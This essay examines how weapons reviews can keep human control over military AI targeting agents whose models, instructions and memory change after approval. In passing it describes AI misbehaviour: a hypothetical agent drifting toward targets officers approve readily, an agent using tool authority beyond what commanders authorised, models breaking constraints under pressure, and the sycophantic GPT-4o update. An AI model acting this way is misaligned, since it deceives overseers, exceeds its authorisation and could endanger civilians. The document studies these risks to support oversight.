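# Model updates after weapons review: keeping human control over military AI agents that change

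## What a weapons review approves and why later updates matter

In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether international law permits the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before adopting it. Lawyers often call this an Article 36 review, after the article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires it. Reviewers assess the system's design, its test results and the armed forces' intended use for it as they stand at the time of the review.

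Armed forces have begun to buy agents for intelligence and targeting work. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools, documents and stored memory. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", a set of agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" at the launch. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) quote this promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and ask how much confidence present test methods can justify. Such agents keep changing after the tests. The company behind the model releases new versions, which the Department aims to deploy within 30 days. Staff connect new documents and tools, and the agent adds to its own memory. Within months,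 the system in use may differ from the one that lawyers examined.

### The Article 36 duty

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. This duty begins when the state starts to study the weapon, means or method, and applies again when the state develops, acquires or adopts it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) stresses that a purchasing state must do its own review and may not rely on the vendor's or another state's view of legality.

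Far fewer states are known to review their weapons than have joined the treaty. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 states parties to the Protocol and found at least twenty states with a review process, some of them outside the Protocol. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) is one of the fuller public accounts of how a state reviews weapons. Military lawyers review equipment when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular item, and when the finished item enters service. Two lawyers sign each review.

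Does an agent that fires nothing need a weapons review? The targeting agent, an invented example, runs on a commercial language model that the vendor hosts. It searches a store of intelligence documents and can call four tools: a map, a service that points sensors at a chosen place, a lookup of the no-strike list (sites that forces must not attack, such as hospitals), and a form for nominating targets. Each completed form goes to an officer, who approves or rejects it.

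In Buchan's view, Article 36 covers the targeting agent because a "means" of warfare includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He includes Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas to mark people and buildings as possible targets, even though people made the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not covered. The UK lawyers also review software that processes target data. The answer is less clear in the United States, where the duty covers only weapons and weapon systems, and a program several human steps away from any munition may well fall outside it.

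### What reviewers examine and what their approval permits

Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from the principle that reviewers cannot assess a means of warfare in isolation from its expected method of use. They therefore need a description of the weapon, evidence of how it performs, and an account of how forces will use it. For AI, Buchan adds the training process to this list. The UK lawyers ask for computer modelling and the results of tests and trials, including live firing. They also send their draft to the procurement team to confirm that they have understood the technology.

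They then ask a fairly stable set of questions about that material. Pump Court Chambers, a barristers' chambers that advises defence manufacturers, lists them: whether any specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, whether it may do severe and lasting damage to the environment, and whether foreseeable changes in the law would affect it. Several of these hardly apply to the targeting agent, and its reviewers will have more difficulty with the rules on who may be attacked and whether the agent makes those rules easier or harder for people to follow. They would want to know how often it nominates a civilian building as a target, whether it consults the no-strike list every time, and how it handles thin or contradictory intelligence. Good scores alone may not satisfy them because, as Buchan points out, without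 a technical explanation for a strong record, compliance may owe more to luck than to judgement.

Approval is often conditional, since the treaty asks whether a weapon would be prohibited in "some" circumstances as well as "all". Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. These limits then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. If experts cannot satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is predictable, Buchan expects stricter limits, such as defensive use only or direct human control throughout. Reviewers of the targeting agent might permit it to nominate only fixed military installations in one theatre, and require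 a check of the no-strike list before each nomination form and an officer's decision after it.

The permission therefore applies to a combination of system, use and conditions. By design, it leaves other legal questions open. Buchan describes a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because she hears rustling, which is probably an indiscriminate attack, and another who fires into similar woodland after intelligence warned of an ambush from there, which probably is not. No weapons review could settle that difference in advance. Commanders judge it from what they know at the time, as they do when they weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

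### Control before use and control at the moment of use

Design-time human control is control that people exercise before a system is used, by fixing what it may do, against what, and with whose approval. For the targeting agent, this includes giving it four tools and no link to a weapon, choosing what goes into its document store, and requiring an officer to approve the form before any strike. Control at the moment of use is that officer's decision to approve or reject a particular nomination.

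People have exercised most of their control over an autonomous weapon by the time they switch it on. The ICRC (2026) objects to these weapons because a user who activates one cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

Both kinds exist for the targeting agent, but the officer can catch only part of what the designers missed. The officer sees the forms that arrive, but not which documents the agent chose to search or which candidates never became forms. Richard and colleagues argue that a system that selects its own sources takes over a share of the decision. They also warn against taking comfort from approval rates, which rise when the system becomes more reliable but also when approving becomes a habit. If a new model version searches differently, the set of possible targets can change while the officer's screen looks the same.

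### The parts of an agent

Richard and colleagues separate three levels. The model is the language model itself. The agent is the model plus the software around it. The deployed system is one or more agents together with the people and the organisation that use them. Richard and colleagues then divide an agentic system into seven parts. The list below gives each part in the invented case.

| Part | What it does | In the targeting agent |
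|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | Carries instructions in and results out; lets a person watch and override | The screen on which the officer approves or rejects |
| Orchestrator | Runs the control loop that divides the task and calls the model repeatedly | The program that takes a request through to a form |
| Model | Interprets, reasons and selects the next action | The vendor's hosted model |
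| Memory and data | Keeps context within and between sessions; holds documents and the rules for searching them | The intelligence store and notes from earlier sessions |
| Tools | Let the agent fetch information or act | Map, sensor tasking, no-strike list, nomination form |
| Environment | Surrounds the agent and feeds it, adversaries included | The theatre, its reports, and anyone who plants false ones |
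| Delegated instances | Take on sub-tasks from the orchestrator | None |

The vendor supplies one of the seven rows. A change in any of the other six can also alter which buildings end up on a form, and several can change while the model stays the same.

### Learning before and after fielding

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the simpler arrangement, the maker trains the model, freezes its weights, and tests it before shipping it. Reviewers then have a fixed system to examine, even if it is hard to explain.

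Other systems keep learning in the field. Buchan is concerned about AI that can "acquire, update, accumulate, and exploit knowledge throughout its lifecycle", so even thorough testing shows only what it was like at an early stage.

The targeting agent falls between the two. Its weights stay fixed while it works, as they usually do in agents on commercial language models, so an engineer could truthfully say that it does not learn in service. But its memory carries over from one session to the next. Richard and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical agent that maintains the picture of a naval task group across watch rotations. The relieving officer inherits both the agent's observations and its earlier inferences, with nothing to mark which is which. Because the software version has not changed, no procedure requires new tests. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested configuration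 but remove the reason for having the agent.

Vendor updates can also reintroduce learning. Each version of a commercial model may have fixed weights when released, but a headquarters that switches to a newer version gets the results of training done after the review.

### The stability assumption

The stability assumption is that the system in use still behaves like the one people tested and reviewed. Richard and colleagues divide this assumption into three parts.

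Under the first, repeated trials are alike. Their outputs can differ, but trials under the same conditions must be independent draws from one stable process, so that the results of one batch help predict the next. Suppose the targeting agent completes 2,000 test runs and never nominates a site on the no-strike list. If the runs are independent, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs) puts the true failure rate below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Now suppose the runs share a memory, so that the outcomes of any two have a correlation of just 0.01. For estimating an average rate, the 2,000 runs then carry about as much information as 95 independent ones (2,000 divided by 1 + 1,999 × 0.01), and the bound loosens, very roughly, to 3 per cent. Richard and colleagues give no such figures, but they do point out that dependent errors lead testers to understate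 their uncertainty. Within a single run, each step also feeds the next, so a small early difference can grow, and two staffs who give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans without either having made a mistake.

The second part is that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. In practice, new tests happen only when somebody modifies the system and records the change. But an agent's behaviour can change through its instructions, tools, runtime rules and memory while the base model keeps the same version number. Existing monitoring also focuses more on the data going into a system than on what the system does.

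The third assumption is that the agent's objective stays fixed from test design through to use. Agents break a broad goal into smaller ones and rearrange these as circumstances change, which is much of their appeal. But an agent that reorders its priorities because the intelligence has changed looks the same from outside as one that has misread the commander's intent, and Richard and colleagues find no settled test criterion that separates the two. Suppose the targeting agent is asked to find air-defence sites but drifts towards nominating whatever kind of site officers approve most readily. The paperwork might still be in order, but the agent would no longer be serving the use that the reviewers assessed.

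### Shells, missiles and software

An artillery shell met these conditions fairly well. Shells from one production lot scatter around the aim point in a similar pattern, so firings on a range are a decent guide to firings in war. Propellant ages slowly, and storage tests can track the changes. A redesign needs new drawings and a factory order, which somebody has to sign. The objective belongs to the gunner, so the shell has none of its own that could drift. A guided missile met the conditions less completely, since new software can change what its seeker homes in on while the airframe stays the same. Pump Court Chambers is still broadly right that, for most of the history of weapons reviews, the weapon lawyers assessed was the same one used in war.

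Ordinary machine-learning systems lose accuracy after release as the population or the surroundings change. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws lessons from cyber weapons, which also evolve, on when a learning AI tool should trigger a review. Even conventional equipment can change quickly. The UK Ministry of Defence describes weapons that its forces develop or alter very quickly in response to events on the battlefield. In these cases, lawyers advise orally if necessary and write the full advice afterwards. Under the ministry's rule, any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

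Weapons review can work for weapons that change, as long as someone notices and declares each change and the changes come slowly enough for lawyers to keep up. An AI agent can violate both conditions in the same week.

### From tested to fielded behaviour

Richard and colleagues derived the three parts of the stability assumption by screening 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They extracted 240 testing practices, counting one only where the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system being tested, keeping only assumptions that the method's description stated or directly implied.

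That left eight assumptions. Three are that testers can specify in advance the system's range of behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other systems. Another three make up the stability assumption. The seventh is that tests of the components remain a reliable guide to the assembled system, and the eighth is that a human operator can supervise that system. The authors also interviewed about a dozen specialists, and they conclude that the properties of agents weaken all eight assumptions.

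An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the targeting agent, the claim might be that it does not nominate sites on the no-strike list, and the evidence might be the 2,000 clean runs. The argument connecting them, which people seldom write down, is that the agent now at work in the headquarters will behave as the agent in those runs did. If the model changes or the memory fills, the runs are still an accurate record, but of a different system. Richard and colleagues' main finding is that this step from tested to fielded behaviour is the weak point. A file can therefore satisfy every procedural requirement and still give little reason to trust the system in use.

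The study rests on public documents, and its authors concede that classified programmes, or working practices that never reach a formal framework, may already close some of the gaps. They ran no experiments, and inferred the strain on test methods from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods. This evidence gives good support to the claim that the connecting argument needs its own defence. It does not show how much a given agent's behaviour will change in a month, and some agents may hardly change at all.

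They also think the argument may be repairable. They find that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims could hold up if the methods behind them mature. Where evidence is missing, a named owner and an expiry date can partly make up for it. For the targeting agent, a narrower claim would be that separate software rejects any nomination form without a fresh no-strike lookup attached. That claim can still hold after the model changes, provided the separate software and its link to the no-strike list stay the same. But it covers less, because a form with a lookup on the wrong coordinates would pass.

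## Recording what was reviewed and deciding what the approval covers

Anyone who claims that an agent, or the separate software that checks its forms, is unchanged since the review needs a written record of what the reviewers examined. The reviewed configuration is the exact set of model, settings, instructions, documents, tools, memory and human roles that a review covered. The record should be detailed enough for someone who took no part in the review to compare it with the running system a year later.

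*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, has similar reporting requirements. To comply in full, developers state which tested versions were identical to the deployed one, or that none was. If they also tested other versions, they say which of these had all the deployed safeguards in place. If they never tested the final version, they estimate how much its capabilities differ from those of a version they did test. Weapons reviewers could ask a procurement team for the same information.

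### The record for the targeting agent

The table shows a completed record for the targeting agent, and both the agent and the entries are invented. "Headquarters" means the staff who run the agent.

| Item | Entry in the record | Who can hold it constant | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor's release of 2 March, under its full dated name; no fingerprint | Vendor | Vendor; headquarters can only log the name that comes back with each answer |
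| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2; a cap on answer length | Headquarters, if the vendor's interface allows it | Headquarters, from its log of requests |
| System instructions | Three pages, version 7, with fingerprint | Headquarters | Anyone who has the file |
| Safety filters | Vendor's standard filter; no local one | Vendor | Vendor; headquarters sees only the refusals |
| Document store | Six named feeds; a dated copy of the contents used in testing | Headquarters, for the feeds but not for what arrives in them | Store administrator, from the log of additions |
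| Tools and permissions | Map and no-strike list, read only; sensors inside one theatre; right to submit forms but not to approve them | Headquarters | Security staff, who compare live permissions with the list |
| Stored memory | Empty at the start of testing; notes build up afterwards | Headquarters, by wiping it or restoring a copy | Headquarters, from dated copies |
| Serving software | Vendor's hosting service; the headquarters' own control program, release 2.4 | Vendor for the first, headquarters for the second | Each for its own part |
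| Human roles and training | One trained targeting officer decides each form, at most 20 per shift | Headquarters | Commander, from rosters and training records |

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one character, or one of a model's billions of weights, gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If the headquarters ran an open model on its own servers, an engineer could recompute the fingerprint of the weights at every start-up and compare it with the record. With a hosted model, the weights never leave the vendor. The vendor can sign a statement that the model behind a given name has a given fingerprint, but the headquarters still has to trust the vendor.

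A fingerprint shows whether a file has changed, but not what changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the fingerprint, just as deleting the rule about the no-strike list does. Keeping a separate fingerprint for each item, along with the old file, lets someone see which item changed and compare the two versions.

Sampling settings control how the model picks each next word from the probabilities it has computed. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives "military" a probability of 60 per cent and "civilian" 40 per cent. A temperature of 0.2 raises both figures to the fifth power and rescales them, so "military" comes up about 88 per cent of the time. If a headquarters believes its agent is running at 0.2 while the service applies 1, the agent will behave noticeably differently from what it expects. Users can't always choose these settings. *What Makes a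 Good AI Review?* (2026), which compares AI systems that review scientific papers, used Anthropic's Claude models through a software kit that managed the temperature and length limit internally, so the researchers could set neither directly. Fixed settings don't guarantee identical answers either. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which repeated runs varied substantially under settings that users expected to give the same output every time.

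The serving software, which runs the model and passes requests to it, is even harder to record. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) collected all its model output within eleven days in May 2026. No model version changed in that time, but the paper notes that the serving infrastructure might have. It treats the model's behaviour as stable partly because the period was so short, an argument that a headquarters using an agent for a year can't rely on.

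The document store and the memory have to keep growing while the agent works, so the record can hold a dated copy of each and rules for which feeds may add documents, what the agent may write into its notes, and who may delete them.

The record should specify what each tool allows the agent to do. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning agent that uses whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander authorised that use. An entry for "sensor tasking" should therefore state which sensors the agent can task, over what area, and whether it can take one away from another unit.

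Because people rotate, the last row specifies the officer's qualification and workload rather than a named person. An approval based on an officer receiving 20 forms a shift does not cover one who receives 200.

### How a record goes wrong

The most common failure is that a model's name stays the same when the model changes. Vendors commonly offer a model under a general product name as well as a dated release name, and they point the product name at each new release. Suppose the targeting agent's control program uses the product name. After the vendor switches to a new release, the record and the running system still show the same name. An auditor who compares them finds nothing wrong, but the 2,000 clean test runs were done on a model that the agent no longer uses.

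A record can also name the right model but omit its instructions. Suppose the instructions in version 7 told the agent to nominate a site only when two independent reports confirmed it. Forms are arriving slowly, so a staff officer changes "two independent reports" to "reliable reporting". If the reviewers relied on the two-report rule, one of the grounds for their approval is gone, but a file that lists only the model and its version would not show the change.

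Tests with a component switched off cause a different problem. If the contractor tested the agent without the vendor's safety filter and the headquarters fielded it with the filter on, the filter might block reports that describe casualties in detail, possibly including some that identify a building as a field hospital. The officer would see only a form with less information in it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that operators who depend on a vendor's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why a system suppressed or refused an output.

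A single new connection can also make a correct record out of date. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an ally with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authorisation connects its system to a shared coalition network. The connection is technically routine, but from that moment the certified list of connected systems is out of date, and so is the boundary that settled what each nation was accountable for.

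### What current rules ask for

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that the US Department of War's chief information officer signed on 31 August 2026 and that took effect on 8 September, requires software teams to keep a "record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The requirement appears in the part on AI in software development and covers only AI that helps to write or test code. If a contractor used a coding model to write the targeting agent's control program, the record must include that model and its version. The requirement doesn't cover the model inside the agent, which produces nominations and no software, unless somebody also uses it to write or test code. News reports by Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, and by MeriTalk also present it as a rule for software teams.

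Other parts of the instruction come closer to what a weapons reviewer needs. Software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of its components, how its makers built it and its security. For the software that this part covers, DoW also requires a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody and a component list that includes commercial products built into a system. These rules suit the control program well, but how they apply to a hosted model is less clear, because the headquarters receives the model's answers and never holds the model itself. A separate inventory of commercial software subscriptions, which must include versions, might include the model's name. For every AI-enabled capability, the department's component organizations must also set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them in operation. None of these provisions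 requires a record of the agent's instructions, filter settings or stored notes, and none connects the required records to a legal review.

Australia's defence policy covers the human row of the table better. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and a document for each delegation or transfer of that responsibility. A reviewer would still have to request the rest of the table.

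### Tying the approval to a system's identity

A record of what was reviewed helps only if someone consults it, so Blycha and colleagues want the comparison with the running system to happen automatically. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, the owner enters an AI system in a legal registry under an identified person or organisation accountable for it. The entry includes a commitment to the system's identity and state, which serves as a fingerprint for the whole system. A rule-checker that travels with the agent compares the running system with this entry before evaluating any proposed action, and does not evaluate the action if the comparison fails.

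For defence, they recommend that forces register each autonomous system together with its model state, and tie the weapons review to that registered state. The next check would then reveal any change made after the review, and the system would lose some or all of its authority under terms its owner had set in advance. They count an unauthorised learning update as grounds for withdrawing authority. They also hold that the duty of review should apply again when a fielded system has diverged from the reviewed one.

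Each registered system has a grade showing whether its model state is fixed, versioned, or attested by the provider. The targeting agent could not get the strongest grade because only the vendor can see the weights. A commander could at least see from the grade that the approval depends on the vendor's word, and an ally could demand a stronger grade before accepting the agent's nominations.

Stored memory makes the scheme harder to apply. If the commitment covered the agent's notes, the comparison would fail after the first session, but if it left them out, an agent that had picked up a false belief about a whole district would pass. Cryptography can't settle which changes count as a change of state, so someone has to decide item by item.

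Logs have a similar weakness. Blycha and colleagues point out that a chain of linked records can prove that nobody altered an entry after writing it, but not that every action produced an entry. Proving the latter requires forcing every action through a single checkpoint that records it before it happens.

AULA is a design that nobody has yet shown to work for a military agent. The AULA paper lists empirical validation and the detailed specification of the protocols among its open questions, and leaves use with lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. It also invites governments to confidential commercial discussions, so it is not a disinterested source. But the central idea can be applied without most of AULA's machinery. A short script could recompute the fingerprints of the targeting agent's instructions, tool definitions and control program at each start-up, and block the agent from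 starting if any had changed. The script would miss changes on the vendor's side, where the headquarters most needs help.

### Approving a version or approving limits

Reviewers can attach their approval to the whole record. The approval then covers the model released on 2 March with version 7 of the instructions and everything else in the table, and a change to any fixed entry suspends it until someone has checked the change. The main advantage is that the test results apply directly to the approved system. But a force that wants new models within 30 days of release would have to renew the approval about as often as it adopts them.

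Alternatively, reviewers can approve limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, and let the model itself change. Wei and Shu argue for building military AI this way. They want the state to own the software that routes tasks, applies restrictions, sends doubtful cases to senior people and controls final authorisation. Vendors' models would supply analysis in a common format and remain replaceable. Above all, they say, critical limits should not depend solely on instructions to a vendor's model or on filters that the vendor manages. Their argument is conceptual, and they withhold how their design works as a trade secret, so outsiders can't test whether it works as they claim.

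The idea works well for some conditions on the targeting agent. In the earlier version of the no-strike check, the agent could attach a lookup for the wrong coordinates. A better gate reads the coordinates on each incoming form, queries the no-strike list itself, rejects the form if the point is too close to a listed site, and logs the result. Given the same form and list, it reaches the same decision whichever model filled in the form, and an investigator can replay that decision later. The check works only if no form can reach the officer by another route.

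The gate still doesn't check whether the coordinates are correct. If a new model misreads a grid reference and places a hospital two kilometres from its true position, the gate checks the wrong place and lets the form through. It also can't protect a clinic that nobody has added to the list. Blycha and colleagues concede more generally that coded clauses don't constrain anything their drafters left out.

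Now suppose the reviewers also allow the agent to nominate military vehicles. The gate can require the form to say "military vehicle", but the model writes those words. If the old model mistook 1 civilian lorry in 100 for a military one and the new model mistakes 3, the number nominated out of 1,000 civilian lorries rises from 10 to 30, and all of those forms can pass the gate. The officer might catch some of these mistakes, but the reviewers' evidence about the error rate came from the old model.

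| Condition of approval | What enforces it | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| The site lies inside the theatre | Gate compares coordinates with a boundary | Holds for the coordinates on the form |
| The site is not on the no-strike list | Gate does its own lookup | Holds for the coordinates on the form |
| An officer decides every form | Agent has no permission to approve | Holds, though the officer may face a different mix of forms |
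| The vehicle is military | Model's judgment, then the officer's | Needs new evidence |
| The agent weighs contradictory reports | Instructions to the model | Needs new evidence |

Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that code can enforce thresholds, boundaries, expiry dates and access rights, while duties that depend on context need an evaluator, which may be a person, a specified model or both. If the headquarters uses a second model to judge whether a vehicle is military, that model needs its own row in the record, and vendor updates to it raise the same problem.

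A coded rule can also treat very different actions as the same. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force commits itself. A rule that lets the agent reassign only units under its own commander would allow both.

The best evidence for limits outside the model comes from tests of public-service advice, which Blycha and colleagues describe. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues placed the same layer of fixed rules around ten models from five vendors. The rules narrowed the spread in the models' refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, which is still large for models under identical rules, and made every model more accurate about when to refuse. The researchers also had language models draft and audit the test questions,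 and some of the agreement between vendors came from questions that carried their own policy text. In a later study, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino found that a similar rule layer improved all four models they tested, but they restrict their recommendations to single-turn advice and exclude agents.

Replacing a model can also break things unrelated to the limits. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* describes an attempt to move one of its reviewing systems from an OpenAI model to Claude Opus. The system then produced repetitive or cut-off reviews, and the researchers went back to the original model. Their adapted software may have been as much to blame as the new model. If a similar failure happened in a headquarters, the gate would still reject bad forms, but the agent would no longer produce useful ones.

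For the targeting agent, a split approval makes more sense than either extreme. Approval of the theatre boundary, the gate's lookup and the officer's decision can stand as long as the software and permissions behind them stay the same. The finding that the agent tells military vehicles from civilian ones well enough should be recorded with the model, instructions and settings tested, and should lapse when any of them changes. The record also needs a separate row for the gate, with its fingerprint, the source of the no-strike list and the name of whoever may edit the gate. That person should not belong to the team that tunes the agent, because that team would be tempted to loosen the gate when it rejects too many forms.

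## Changes to the model: new vendor versions and fine-tuning

Under the split approval, the finding that the targeting agent can tell military vehicles from civilian ones lapses whenever its model changes. This rule is worthwhile because comparisons of real versions show that successive versions often behave differently, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

### How a vendor makes a new version

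Vendors build language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The pre-trained model can continue a document but follows instructions poorly, so the vendor trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training for the models in ChatGPT. The model first learns from good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

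A new version can differ at any of these stages. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each with new post-training and all under the same product name. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, the changes began earlier in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes to the pre-training data, the grading during reinforcement learning, and the safety training that helps the model resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its restrictions).

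Every task the model performs draws on the same weights, so training aimed at one skill can alter others. Small changes in what training rewards can also have abrupt effects. In an invented example, one reward signal measures accuracy and another measures user approval. A frank answer earns 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 70 per cent of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.69. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

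### What an average score hides

Suppose the headquarters tests a new model for the targeting agent on 1,000 cases. The old model got 900 right and the new one gets 930. But on the 50 cases involving a field hospital, the score fell from 49 to 41, so the new model makes nine errors where the old one made one. If the reviewers had relied on the old hospital result, the gain on other cases wouldn't make up for the loss.

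*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. In one example, an older model in Alibaba's Qwen series correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey. The paper studies six pairs of openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved.

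Rechecking only the cases that were difficult for the old model could miss some flips. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's difficulty or low confidence didn't fully explain the flips, and explained less as the tasks got harder. Their models were small by current standards, with up to nine billion weights, and gave one answer per question, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the problem in a large commercial model.

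### The 2023 comparison and its critics

The best-known early measurement of changes between model versions is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered under the same names. One task was to decide whether a number was prime, tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. On another task, counting a special kind of number in a short interval, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent.

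These figures don't establish that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, though people shared them as proof. The June version called nearly 99 per cent of the numbers composite, which would score about 50 per cent on a test split evenly between primes and composites. It had also stopped working through the steps the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The paper's first version had tested only primes, where a model that always answers "composite" scores almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023), objected that readers had mistaken the change in behaviour the study measured for a loss of capability. They made a similar point about the coding test, which failed working code if it was wrapped in formatting marks.

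The objection is right about capability, but behaviour matters more for a weapons review. If the targeting agent's instructions tell the model to check the no-strike list before writing a form, and a new version skips that step, it matters little that the new version could have done it. A headquarters might restore the old behaviour by rewriting the instructions, but only after someone noticed the change.

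Another 2023 study, *ChatLog*, followed ChatGPT over several months and found scores moving both ways. Its score on a reading-comprehension test dropped from 58.07 to 48.20 between March and April. On a test of recognising emotions in text, it rose from 24.90 in June to 28.88 in July, then fell back to 25.10 by September. The models in these studies are long out of date, but the results still show that a service can change substantially within weeks while its name stays the same.

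### Comparisons of recent versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three successive OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 public test questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points between versions and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels at random, no question met these criteria.

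| Change of version | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
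| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. On the instruction test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, with 34 prompts improving, 25 getting worse and the rest unchanged or unclear. Some changes also cancel out across versions. In mathematics, 23 per cent of questions changed reliably at the first update and 24 per cent at the second, but only 15 per cent differed between the first model and the last. A headquarters that skips a version therefore can't combine two published comparisons and needs its own direct comparison of the old and new models.

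Much of the latest loss in following instructions came from format. Xu and Wu scored the answers twice, once strictly and once ignoring surface details of layout. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell 3.9 points and the loose score fell 0.04. An officer reading the agent's answer would hardly notice such a change, but the gate that reads coordinates from the nomination form might fail if the model puts a number in a different place than the program expects.

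These results cover one vendor's models answering single questions, whereas an agent works through chains of steps. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so the share of questions with changed results would probably be smaller on routine work. Public tests like these barely cover military work. The knowledge test had four questions on military science, and the average score on them went from 54.5 per cent to 27.0 and then to 43.0, but almost nothing can be concluded from so few questions.

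Judging whether a document is relevant to a search is closer to what the targeting agent does. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tracked this skill across several model families. Under one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two of Meta's open models, lost 6.7 per cent of the judgements the older model had got right, while going back lost 21.8 per cent of those the newer model had got right. Returning to an old version is therefore also a change, and a headquarters that had come to rely on the new model's strengths would lose some of them. The losses depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and a second prompt produced far more of them in nearly all families. Losses generally shrank as the models matured.

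The failures can also be odd and specific to one version. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of successive Claude models, several versions returned an empty data file because of security concerns where an older one had filled it in. One version wrote code in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped its output in unrequested fields. The database and login functions stayed stable. One function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day. The paper takes this as a sign of an unannounced change in the vendor's infrastructure, but a single failure could equally be ordinary variation between runs.

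More capable models don't reliably show more restraint. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark that pressured models to achieve a result. Many broke their constraints, and newer generations were not consistently safer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of how the update passed its checks.

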